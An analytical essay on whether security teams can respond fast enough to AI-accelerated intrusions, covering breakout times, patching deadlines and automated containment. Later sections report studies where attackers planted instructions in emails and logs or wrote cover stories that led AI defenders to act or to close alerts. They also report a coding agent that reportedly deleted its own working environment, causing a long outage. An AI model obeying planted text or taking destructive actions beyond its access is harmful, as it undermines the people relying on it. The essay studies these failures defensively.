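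Detection takes 30 seconds, about 1% of the total. More than half of the 45 minutes passes after the analyst has worked out the scope, in asking for permission and waiting for it. The timeline stops at the approval, so it leaves out the time needed to isolate anything. (It also starts with the attack, not the alert, which makes Medairy and Turner's description wrong by half a minute.)

Faster approval would not have made this SOC fast enough, because its response would have taken 30 minutes even without the last 15. According to the same page, the attacker had spread to other machines after three minutes, so the SOC had even less time than the six minutes Booz Allen advertises. By then the alert had been in the queue for one minute and nobody had looked at it. On these figures, only a response that began before anyone read the alert could have kept the attacker to one machine.

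The figures have limits as evidence. Booz Allen was testing its own product, Vellox Striker, and published the results on a page that invites readers to book a test of their defenses. The attacker found four machines, far fewer than a typical company has. Booz Allen doesn't disclose how many times it ran the test or what defenses the network had. It is also unclear whether real analysts carried out the SOC's steps. After the first alert, every time in the SOC column is a whole number of minutes, and from the fifth minute on, every time is a multiple of five. These times look more like a typical schedule than measurements.

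The simulated attacker also got in through a publicly known flaw. If the network's owner had installed a fix, the attacker would have needed another way in, and the SOC might never have had to try to stop the attack in time.

Real intruders are usually slower than the simulated attacker. Sophos reports that attackers take 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts on a network. The simulated attacker controlled the equivalent server after four minutes, about 50 times as fast. A SOC that responds in 45 minutes would be too slow to stop Vellox Striker, but it would respond to an intruder moving at the pace Sophos reports more than two and a half hours before they reached Active Directory. That might well be too late to prevent the breakout, but it could still prevent most of the damage.

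### Measured containment times

Some SOCs take far longer than 45 minutes. In ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes*, a company executive says containment without automation takes 16 hours on average, about 28 times ReliaQuest's average breakout time of 34 minutes. A year earlier, ReliaQuest reported 6.3 hours for the same measure, about eight times the average breakout time then.

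Human analysts' average containment time probably became two and a half times as long in a year because ReliaQuest's customers automated the easy cases and left the difficult ones to people, rather than because analysts slowed down that much. If so, comparing this average with the four minutes ReliaQuest reports for automation, which it sells, would make automation look better than it is, because the two averages would cover different kinds of incident. ReliaQuest's announcements also don't specify when it starts measuring containment time. If it starts at the alert, the figures exclude the time taken to detect the attack.

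Even so, 16 hours is so much longer than 34 minutes that no plausible correction would reverse the result. A SOC that takes anywhere near 16 hours to respond stops none of the five intruders in the example.

### Where the time goes

Part of the delay comes from the number of alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, only two of them real, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each. Checking them all would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, so the SOC ranks the alerts and leaves the lowest-ranked ones for later. Medairy and Turner argue that AI-enabled attacks make this worse by producing more probes and alerts, so the quiet intrusions most likely to succeed are also the ones analysts are most likely to miss.

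Faster hand-offs between criminal groups have made ranking alerts riskier. An infection from a fake browser update looks minor, and when hand-offs took hours, an analyst could often leave it until later in the shift and still be in time. Now that the median hand-off takes 22 seconds, the second group may have access before the alert reaches the queue. Mandiant advises companies to treat such routine alerts as signs of a larger intrusion to come. This is sensible, but it gives many more alerts high priority with no more analysts to handle them.

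The rest of the delay comes from the damage a defender's mistake can do. An attacker who tries a wrong password loses a few seconds, while a SOC that isolates the payroll server over a false alarm stops the payroll, and someone will have to justify the decision. That is why the analyst in Booz Allen's timeline asks for permission. Medairy and Turner compare the defender to someone competing in a weight vest, and list approval chains, regulations, fragmented ownership and budget constraints among the weights. Most of these exist for good reasons, so a company that simply removed them would respond faster but make more mistakes.

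### Dwell time

Approval delays matter only once the SOC knows about an intruder, which often takes far longer than anything in Booz Allen's timeline. Mandiant found that median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, nearly 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. In an intrusion that lasts two weeks before detection, a 15-minute wait for the incident commander's approval makes no difference.

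Mandiant's cases overrepresent slow responses, because a company that isolates an intruder within ten minutes has little reason to hire investigators. But they show that detection can be by far the longest delay, whereas the alert in Booz Allen's test came after 30 seconds.

Dwell time can lengthen even as attacks speed up because different intruders drive the two figures. Criminals who want a ransom move quickly and then announce themselves. Spies, and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, try to stay unnoticed for as long as possible, and the median dwell time for each was 122 days in 2025. Kutscher calls this a divergence in pacing. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

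The median length of stay can rise even when criminals get faster, if spies make up a larger share of intruders. If four criminals stay for 4, 8, 11 and 20 days and one spy stays for 122, the median is 11 days. If three criminals stay for 3, 7 and 14 days the next year and two spies stay for 122 days each, the median rises to 14 days. The median for criminals alone falls from 9.5 days to 7.

Dwell time can also fall without any improvement in defense. A ransom note ends it just as an alert does, so the figure drops if a gang encrypts everything in two days instead of ten. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found that victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time and discovered it themselves 41% of the time. Sophos, whose median fell to three days, attributes the drop both to faster attackers and to quicker reactions by defenders, particularly at companies that pay an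 outside firm to monitor them around the clock.

The share of intrusions that organizations first detected internally is a better sign of progress. It rose from 43% to 52% in Mandiant's cases, while the share in which an outsider such as the police told the victim fell from 43% to 34%. But the internal share measures who noticed the intrusion, not how soon, so it can rise in a year when dwell time also rises.

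Some of the longest intrusions begin on equipment that sends the SOC no alerts, so using AI to triage alerts faster would not help. Spies have installed BRICKSTORM, a hidden remote-access program, on network devices that can't run ordinary security software, and those intrusions lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they have already deleted the record of how it got in.

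### Patching against exploitation

A defender's time to patch a flaw typically starts when the software's maker publishes a fix, and the defender succeeds by installing the fix before an attacker tries the flaw. According to CyberScoop, Booz Allen's report compares the 15 days that the US government allows for patching certain flaws with the less than ten minutes in which HexStrike allegedly exploited thousands of devices. The evidence for the HexStrike story is poor, as explained above, but the comparison would be misleading even if the story were true.

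Whether a patch arrives in time depends on when the attack begins and hardly at all on how long it lasts. A ten-minute attack that starts on day 20 fails against a company that patched on day 15, but a week-long attack that starts on day one can succeed.

Attackers often start early. Kutscher reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was available. Kutscher concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is available. That may be true, but the mean alone doesn't prove it. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days, yet a company that patched within four days would fix nine of the ten flaws before attackers exploited them.

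Older figures give a better idea of how much the time between disclosure and first attack varies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US federal civilian agencies, published some with *BOD 22-01*, its 2021 directive on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Among the flaws that attackers had exploited, they used 42% on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. Cutting a patching deadline from 14 days after disclosure to three would therefore have let defenders patch before the first attack for at most another 25% of these flaws. No deadline measured in days would have been short enough for the 42% used on the day of disclosure.

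However, these are times until the first attack anywhere in the world. Most organizations are not the first victim, so patching after that attack can still protect them. In the NetScaler case, owners fixed or disconnected some 20,000 devices within about a week, and presumably many did so before anyone attacked their devices.

### The 15-day deadline

The 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks by default, not 15 days, to fix a flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Flaws with an identification number from before 2021 had a six-month deadline, and CISA could shorten either deadline in an emergency. The 15-day figure probably comes from an older rule, CISA's *BOD 19-02*, which gave agencies 15 calendar days to fix critical flaws on internet-accessible systems. That rule applied whether or not a flaw was on the list, and the 15 days began when CISA detected the flaw on the agency's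 system.

The one-day difference hardly matters, but CyberScoop's reference to what "defenders" are given is too broad, because neither rule bound private companies. The 2021 directive also did not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, which belong to some of Booz Allen's most important customers. According to SecurityWeek, agencies faced no penalty for missing the directive's deadlines.

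CISA also adds a flaw to the list only once it has reliable evidence that attackers are using it, so someone had already been attacked by the time the two weeks began. The deadline was meant to protect organizations that hadn't yet been attacked.

On 10 June 2026, three months after Booz Allen's report, CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04. One reason it gave was that AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that the new directive revokes both earlier ones.

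| Directive | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 19-02 | Critical, on internet-facing systems | 15 days |
| BOD 19-02 | High severity, on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
| BOD 22-01 | Known exploited, numbered 2021 or later | 2 weeks |
| BOD 22-01 | Known exploited, numbered before 2021 | 6 months |
| BOD 26-04 | Highest risk | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| BOD 26-04 | Lower risk | 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade |

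For each flaw, agencies now have to ask whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether it gives the attacker total or only partial control. If the first three answers are yes and the attacker would gain total control, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can change its deadline by changing one of these conditions, for example by taking the system off the internet.

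Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these timelines, and FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch or those that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them.

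Three days is a fifth of the figure in Booz Allen's argument, but it is still too slow to prevent breakout. For the most urgent flaws, according to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, an agency begins containment 6 to 24 hours after CISA lists the flaw. That is a reasonable pace for checking systems that may never have had an intruder, but an intruder who is already inside and moves at the average speed will break out before containment begins.

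### How long patching takes

Most organizations take far longer than three days to patch a flaw. CyberScoop reported Verizon's figures for 2025, which cover more than 13,000 organizations. These organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and their median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Medairy and Turner's estimate that a typical firm might take 10 to 14 days is therefore optimistic.

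Kiteworks says Booz Allen's report found that 60% of critical flaws remain open after the 15 days. No other public account of the report mentions this figure, and its source is unclear. The nearest comparison is in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. The data count each flaw on each machine separately. They show that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. This neither confirms nor rules out 60% at day 15.

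Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, unchanged from before. Both this figure and Verizon's 43 days can be right if they count different things. For example, a company with the same flaw on 100 machines may fix the typical machine in nine days but need 43 to fix the last one. The nine-day median also leaves out the worst cases if it covers only flaws that somebody eventually closed. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so the 43 days is the better guide to the risk.

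If the typical fix takes as long as ever, the backlog must come from the number of flaws to fix. Qualys counted 68.7 million cases of flaws on CISA's list four reporting cycles ago and 527.3 million in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of cases its customers patched before CISA listed the flaw rose by 30%, to 63.7 million, but the total rose by 78%. Some of the growth may come from a longer list or from Qualys monitoring more machines, and Abbasi does not separate out these effects.

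According to Abbasi, Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that relies on human triage and approval can go. Abbasi concludes that companies need software to make the repairs, which suits Qualys. But Abbasi also describes a minority of organizations that consistently beat this limit by starting on the most likely targets days or weeks before CISA lists them, so the limit does not seem to be absolute.

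Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find bugs. Defenders were already falling behind on patching, so the surge did not cause the slowdown either.

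## What the report recommends, and what automated defense costs

According to ExecutiveBiz's summary, Booz Allen's March report makes three recommendations: automatic containment that leaders have approved in advance, protection of AI platforms as critical infrastructure, and teams in which AI handles triage and first response while people investigate the harder cases. Automatic containment and AI triage would shorten a SOC's response time. Securing AI platforms mainly protects a new kind of target, which can include the defensive AI itself.

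### Containment approved in advance

Booz Allen's examples of preapproved actions are isolating compromised systems, blocking malicious traffic and revoking suspicious access. Software would take these actions automatically whenever the evidence passed a threshold. People would still decide what happens to a suspicious account, but weeks beforehand and for a whole class of accounts at once.

Suppose an accounts clerk signs in at the office at 2:00 p.m., and at 2:20 somebody signs in to the same account from another country. In an invented example that follows Booz Allen's outline, the response might go like this:

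1. *Signal.* At 2:21 the foreign session opens a file server that the clerk has never used. Either event could be innocent, so the software considers them together.
2. *Confidence threshold.* The software estimates a 92% chance that an intruder has the account. The company requires 90% for automatic action against an ordinary employee's account.
3. *Permitted action.* The software ends the account's open sessions and blocks new ones. It has no authority to delete the account or isolate the file server.
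4. *Rollback.* The software has saved the account's settings, so an analyst can undo the block in one step.
5. *Human review.* An analyst telephones the clerk within 15 minutes, then either restores access or starts a full investigation. The outcome goes into the records that managers use to adjust the threshold.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for AI agents in the SOC, includes a strict version of the fourth step. The agent must write a rollback script for every action it proposes, and it can't take an irreversible action until a person approves. But a rollback only restores the clerk's access and can't undo the effects of the lockout, such as a missed payment deadline.

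Medairy and Turner later divided responses into three tiers by risk. The last column of the table is an inference from their examples.

| Risk | Example | Who decides during the attack | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Quarantine a suspicious file | Software | One file is unavailable for a while |
| Medium | Revoke credentials | Software, once one person confirms | One employee or program stops working |
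| High | None given | A person, following a prepared script | A whole service may stop |

These tiers are more cautious than the March report. ExecutiveBiz lists revoking suspicious access among the automatic actions, but Medairy and Turner want one person to confirm before software revokes credentials. Booz Allen may mean different things by the two phrases, such as ending a session and cancelling a password. If it means the same thing, it now requires a person to confirm the response that matters most against intruders who log in with stolen passwords.

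That person would have to act very quickly, because the simulated attacker in Booz Allen's test had spread before an analyst picked up the alert.

### How many harmless accounts a good detector would lock

The clerk's case assumes that a 92% estimate is right 92% of the time. Detectors rarely do that well, because almost all accounts are harmless on any given day. The numbers in this example are invented:

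1. An organization has 50,000 accounts, and intruders take over one of them each day.
2. Its detector catches 99% of compromised accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones per day.
3. Each day it flags the compromised account, almost always, and about 50 harmless ones.
4. If software locks every flagged account, about 98% of the locks are mistakes.

The detector causes about 18,000 wrongful lockouts a year, more than one for every three accounts. Its error rate is low, but it checks 50,000 accounts every day.

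Requiring a second sign of trouble greatly reduces wrongful lockouts if the two signs are independent. A second detector that also flagged 0.1% of harmless accounts would cut wrongful lockouts from 50 a day to one every 20 days. In practice, the signs often occur together. For example, an employee who flies abroad with a new laptop logs in from an unfamiliar location on an unfamiliar device. If the second detector flagged a tenth of the harmless accounts that the first had flagged, five wrongful lockouts a day would remain.

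Whether 50 mistakes for each success is too many depends on what a mistake costs. Automatic action beats waiting for a person when

p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, q is the probability that the intruder would break out before a person responded, L is the damage that stopping the breakout prevents, and C is the harm done by acting on a false alarm. This simple version assumes the software always acts in time.

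Suppose L is $100,000. Let q be 0.8, because four of the five invented breakouts used earlier (1, 4, 10, 20 and 110 minutes) would finish before a 45-minute response. If wrongly locking out an ordinary employee costs $500, automatic action saves money on average whenever p is above about 0.6%. The detector is right about 2% of the time, so the company should let it lock accounts even though nearly all the locks are wrong. If the action is instead to isolate a server that runs the company's online shop, and a mistake costs $200,000, p must be above about 71%.

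This is a good argument for Booz Allen's tiers, but it also shows why copying another company's thresholds is risky. If intruders took over one account a week instead of one a day, only about one lockout in 350 would hit a compromised account, and locking ordinary accounts automatically would cost more than it saved. The $500 figure may also be too low, because 50 lockouts a day send 50 people to the help desk to restore their access, and an intruder who wants a password reset can hide among them.

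A few months after Booz Allen urged organizations to automate containment, Medairy and Turner conceded that a fast response is valuable only if detection is accurate, and that most organizations' detection isn't yet reliable enough. In their April 2026 survey of more than 100 federal technology and security staff, 52% named the reliability and accuracy of tools as a barrier to AI-based defense.

### Tests of automatic containment

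There is little public evidence on automatic containment, and most of it comes from simulations. ReliaQuest's containment times come from real customers, but they measure speed, not whether the software contained the right thing.

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four AI models the power to isolate machines, block internet domains and reset users' accounts. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents of at most 15 steps, in which an attacker sent a fake email, stole credentials, moved between machines and tried to extract data. Barnes scored the models on their actions and ignored their written reports.

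| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrongful action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they usually acted against something harmless as well. Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with partial restraint because it waited longest and had the lowest rate of wrongful action. Much of that difference arises because it often took no action. Waiting seems to have improved accuracy rather little. Among the incidents in which each model acted, the share with a wrongful action was 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

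These percentages count incidents, so they make the models look worse than a count of actions would. The models took roughly 0.43 wrongful actions for every correct one, so about 30% of their actions were wrong. On the other hand, every simulated incident contained a real attack, whereas most of the activity a SOC's software monitors is harmless, and containing any of that is a mistake. All four models have since had successors. Barnes did not test human analysts on the same incidents, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

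*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares automatic containment with human review in a simulation of a large cloud provider. Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, while automatic containment handled 17 in a median of 8.9 minutes. Of about 16 automatic actions a day, two were wrongful. An average breakout time of 29 minutes makes the faster response attractive, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed many of the attacks that people caught. Canale considers the simulation's favorable results best cases because it gave the defenders complete records from every system.

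Automatic actions can also fail for reasons unrelated to judgment. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defending software that was at first allowed to remove compromised user accounts. The simulated attacker mostly took over the root account, which controls the whole machine, and removing it broke the machine. Some other responses never ran because the monitoring software's queue was full. The testers had assumed that every action would succeed, and a SOC that assumed the same could believe it had contained an intruder who was still active.

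### Outages and industrial systems

A detector may also lack information that people elsewhere in the company have. *SecODD* (2026) takes the idea of specifying the conditions under which a self-driving car may operate and adapts it to cyber defense. It describes a hypothetical case in which an agent notices huge numbers of files being renamed on an important server, a typical sign of ransomware. The agent isolates the server and ends all sessions. But the activity was an approved data migration, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use.

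*SecODD* proposes three fairly simple remedies. The agent loses its authority to act when it can't see the calendar of planned changes, it needs two independent signs of ransomware before acting, and it loses its authority over a type of system after repeated false alarms there. The first remedy takes little to implement and would have prevented this mistake.

As a real-world example of the risks, CyberScoop wrote that Amazon had suffered several outages from software changes made with AI, and that senior engineers now had to approve any AI-assisted code change. Amazon disputes most of this.

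In early March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the sign-off rule covered changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

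Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirement. In the incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with that description. CyberScoop reported the approval requirement as fact on 16 March, after Amazon had denied it. Nobody outside the company can settle the matter from the public accounts.

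An earlier incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is closer to automated defense because an AI agent reportedly acted by itself. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon says it affected one cost-tracking service in one region and blames misconfigured access controls. Amazon confirms that it then added a human check, mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

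None of these incidents involved security software, but an agent with permission to isolate servers could make the same kind of mistake. Both accounts of the AWS incident also imply that the agent had more access than it needed.

In factories and power stations, a wrongful containment can itself be dangerous. If software isolates the computer that operators use to monitor a chemical reactor, the reaction continues but the operators can no longer see it. Locking the account of the engineer on duty during an emergency could be just as bad. In the inequality above, C would include possible injuries, which no rollback script can undo. Cutting the link between the office network and the plant is a safer action to approve in advance, provided the plant can run without it. Neither Barnes nor Canale tested industrial equipment, so their error rates are a poor guide to error rates in these settings.

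### "The adversary gets a vote"

When CyberScoop raised the risks of handing defense to AI, Medairy acknowledged them but replied that "the adversary gets a vote". Attackers already use AI, so Medairy thinks defenders will have to accept more automated remediation, sooner than they would like. Medairy suggests rehearsing attacks to decide how AI agents should respond, what limits they need and which systems to protect first.

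The reply is right that refusing to automate also has a downside. But in the inequality, faster attackers raise only q, the chance that an intruder breaks out before a person responds. They don't make the alarm more likely to be real or a wrongful shutdown less disruptive. In the example, q was already 0.8. If every intruder could break out before the SOC responded, the probability that the alarm is real would need to be 0.5% instead of 0.6% to justify locking an employee's account, and 67% instead of 71% to justify isolating the online shop. A SOC that takes 45 minutes to respond should already be automating actions that are reversible and cause little disruption, and even much faster attackers would barely change the case for automating the more disruptive ones.

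A larger L would change it more. If AI lets an intruder do far more damage after a breakout, a company should accept more false alarms. In the reply CyberScoop reported, Medairy discusses speed and risk tolerance but doesn't make this argument.

Attackers can also manipulate the automation. An attacker who knows that suspicious logins trigger a lockout can cause lockouts on purpose, perhaps locking out the SOC's own staff just before the real attack. Barnes planted misleading instructions in the emails and logs that the models had to read. When the instructions were tailored to the incident, the models acted on planted material in 15–25% of incidents.

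An attacker can also trick the AI into closing an alert. Canale had an attacker rewrite the text it controlled, such as a program's file path or a stated reason for access, until the AI closed the alert. The versions that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that a debugging program had approval for an emergency repair. Among the cases that a small Gemini model had not already closed by mistake, the attacker succeeded in 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against the larger Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% and gained nothing from further attempts. These results favor fixed rules for the most important decisions because persuasion doesn't work on a fixed rule, though an attacker who learns the rule may be able to avoid triggering it.

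### AI platforms as targets

Booz Allen's second recommendation covers the chatbots, assistants and agents that companies connect to their data. The firm wants these treated as critical infrastructure, with enforceable minimum standards that include strong authentication, continuous monitoring, strict access controls and secure settings. Apart from the "critical infrastructure" label, this is what a careful company would already do for an important database.

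The ordinary measures may well be the right ones. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) finds that the most pressing problems with companies' AI are usually basic, and rarely novel attacks such as stealing a model. Booz Allen's *Your AI Tools Aren't Just Targets. They're Open Doors* describes an example. A healthcare company put a chatbot online to explain medical information, but didn't set up the right permissions and controls. An attacker used it to expose a large amount of patients' health information, and didn't need to break into the database because the chatbot already had access.

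The broadest example so far is the Nx attack described earlier, in which the attacker misused AI assistants to steal credentials and affected more than 90 CrowdStrike customers. Stronger authentication on the AI platform would not have kept the code out, because it came in through a poisoned software tool. Limiting what the assistants could read and run would have helped more, since it could have kept them from opening files that contained passwords.

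Booz Allen recommends *least privilege* and *segmentation* as parts of a zero-trust design, in which systems keep checking who is asking for access instead of trusting anyone already inside. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs. It works well with segmentation, which divides a network into sections and controls what can cross between them.

Unlike automatic containment, both measures work before anyone has noticed the intruder. Suppose an intruder takes over a receptionist's laptop and the SOC needs 45 minutes to respond. On an undivided network of 5,000 machines, the intruder can try to reach any of them in that time. If the laptop can connect to only 40 machines, the intruder can reach only those 40, however long the SOC takes, until they get another account or exploit a flaw at the boundary, which takes time. Segmentation also raises p, because a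 receptionist's laptop trying to reach the payroll system is a much clearer signal than an unusual login.

Segmentation does little when an account already has access to everything the thief wants, as in the thefts from online business applications that finish in under five minutes. Least privilege limits that loss but takes a lot of work to maintain. According to Booz Allen's slides, machine and software accounts outnumber human users by as much as 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have to define the proper access for 80,000 such accounts, and every rule that is too strict will stop somebody's work. Companies can at least find and fix those mistakes during normal operations, whereas mistakes in automatically containing a suspected intruder happen during an incident.

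### AI triage with people on the harder cases

The evidence is better for AI-assisted triage than for automatic containment, and it includes a randomized trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI and saw the emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the top of the queue. A third group got the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

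With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that analysts skip every email the agent considers harmless, which accounts for 83% of the gain. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the study. With an agent that was right about 80% of the emails it flagged and caught 80% of the malicious ones, and with more malicious emails in the queue, the figure was 3.1 times.

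Bono planted errors in the agent's verdicts to see how analysts would handle them. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Seeing the verdict did not make analysts more likely to flag a harmless email that the agent had wrongly called malicious. Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking what the agent has cleared, so the agent may as well close those cases itself. The same result could support having analysts check a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the verdict, because analysts who see it are not an independent safeguard.

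The design is strong, but Microsoft was testing its own product, and judging an email is much simpler than investigating an intrusion. A smaller body of vendor-linked work also suggests that AI helps. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and Dropzone AI, which sells AI analysts, compared people working with and without AI on two investigations. Those with AI were 45% faster on one and 61% faster on the other, and also more accurate, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

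AI triage looks riskier in tests that count the attacks it dismisses. In Canale's simulation, language models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three. But they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected, so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

Canale got better results by first using fixed rules to determine which alerts the model could close. Of 127 detected attacks, the rules sent 102 to analysts regardless of the model's conclusion. Gemini 4 handled the other 25 and wrongly closed none of them, while false alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. When Canale repeated the test on new simulated data, the model wrongly closed four attacks. The whole system, including its detection rules, found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune it and 17% of attacks of other types.

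Changing how the AI reasons can help too. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the share of attacks that an AI wrongly dismissed fell from 40.4% to 3.1% when the same model had to state its conclusion and a separate process then reviewed the evidence. The researchers still present the system as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen expects AI to do triage and initial response in seconds. This is realistic for a single judgment, which took Canale's models about one to six seconds. An agent that gathers its own evidence needs longer. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes one that looks for hijacked business accounts and took almost three minutes per account on average. That is quick enough for most breakouts but not for the fastest.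 The system then acts without human involvement, except on certain accounts where a mistake would hurt a real business most.

### The May 2026 policy paper

On 6 May, seven weeks after the report, Medairy made the argument to the federal government in Booz Allen's *America’s Cyber Strategy Into Action*. The paper recommends four reforms: a larger role for private companies in national cyber operations, clearer rules for retaliating against attackers, faster AI-enabled defense, and quicker government purchasing. ExecutiveBiz noted that these match several themes of the Trump administration's cyber strategy. They would also benefit Booz Allen, which gets nearly all its revenue from the government.

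The section on defense repeats much of the March advice as proposals for public policy. Congress and the executive branch would set standards for when automated systems may respond, who oversees them and who is accountable. These standards would fill a gap. In the *SecODD* case, the company that deployed the agent had failed to give it the change calendar, but the supplier and the infrastructure provider shared the blame, and a business that lost a day's sales would want to know which of them pays.

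The paper also emphasizes speed in retaliation, where the case for it is much weaker. A SOC can lock an account without knowing who is using it and unlock it an hour later, but a government has to know who attacked before it strikes back, and it can't undo a mistaken strike. The paper calls for standards of attribution and proportionality but doesn't explain how officials could meet them at AI speed.

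Booz Allen also proposes that the government require rigorous testing of AI in mission-critical systems before deployment. But *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US National Academies, concludes that there is no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI performs defensive work, and that generative AI comes without clear guarantees about its behavior. The National Academies agree with Booz Allen that attackers have the near-term advantage and that AI-enabled defense will become more important. However, they expect monitoring, checking alerts and coordinating a response across teams to be harder to speed up than an attack, so the speed gap is unlikely to close quickly even for organizations that follow all three recommendations.

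## Whether AI-enabled attacks outpaced defenders in 2026

Booz Allen wrote in March that AI-enabled threats "are outpacing" defenses, but its public summaries don't define "outpacing." Four tests make the claim easier to check.

| Test | What would support the warning | Figures for 2026 so far | What the 2027 annual reports would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter intrusion times | Breakout times fall and SOCs don't speed up as much | Individual cases | An average and a median for the year |
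| More breaches or greater losses | Breaches become more common or more costly | A count of intrusions up to June | Full-year incident counts and insurance claims |
| Faster exploitation of new flaws | Attackers strike sooner after disclosure and patching doesn't keep up | January to June, with an update in November | Comparable figures for 2025 and new patching times |
| Attacks run mostly by AI | AI runs a growing share of real intrusions | Individual cases and a count of groups | The share of all intrusions |

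Faster attacks alone would not show that attackers outpaced defenders. If the average breakout time fell from 29 minutes to 20 while SOCs cut their response time from two hours to ten minutes, defenders would have become faster than the average intruder.

### Intrusion times

CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes for 2025 was apparently still its latest figure in September, a month after its yearly threat-hunting report came out. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers quoted it in an interview at the company's conference. CrowdStrike published the 2025 average in February 2026, so a 2026 average is unlikely before early 2027.

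Meyers did describe a very fast intrusion. An AI agent working for VAULT PANDA, a Chinese group, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. A script could go faster still, but Meyers said CrowdStrike watched the agent learn in real time, which a fixed script can't do. Meyers contrasted such cases with breakout time and spoke of entire intrusions that take minutes. But Meyers didn't say when the agent first reached a second machine, or what it had achieved after 58 minutes. (The interviewer, theCUBE, was a paid media partner of the conference.)

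Daniel Shechter, who runs the security company Miggo, made an even broader claim in December. According to Stevens (2026), in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*, he said that attackers with open-source AI tools now take four hours to get from reconnaissance to control of a company, down from weeks. Shechter offered no supporting cases or data, and Miggo sells a product that blocks attacks on flaws its customers haven't patched yet.

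A few very fast cases can't show that the average has fallen, so this test has to wait.

### Breaches and losses

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) covers the 12 months to June 2026, so half of its data come from before the period Booz Allen was warning about. Intrusions rose by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. This edition was the first to count automated attacks as well as hands-on intrusions, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that growth slowed.

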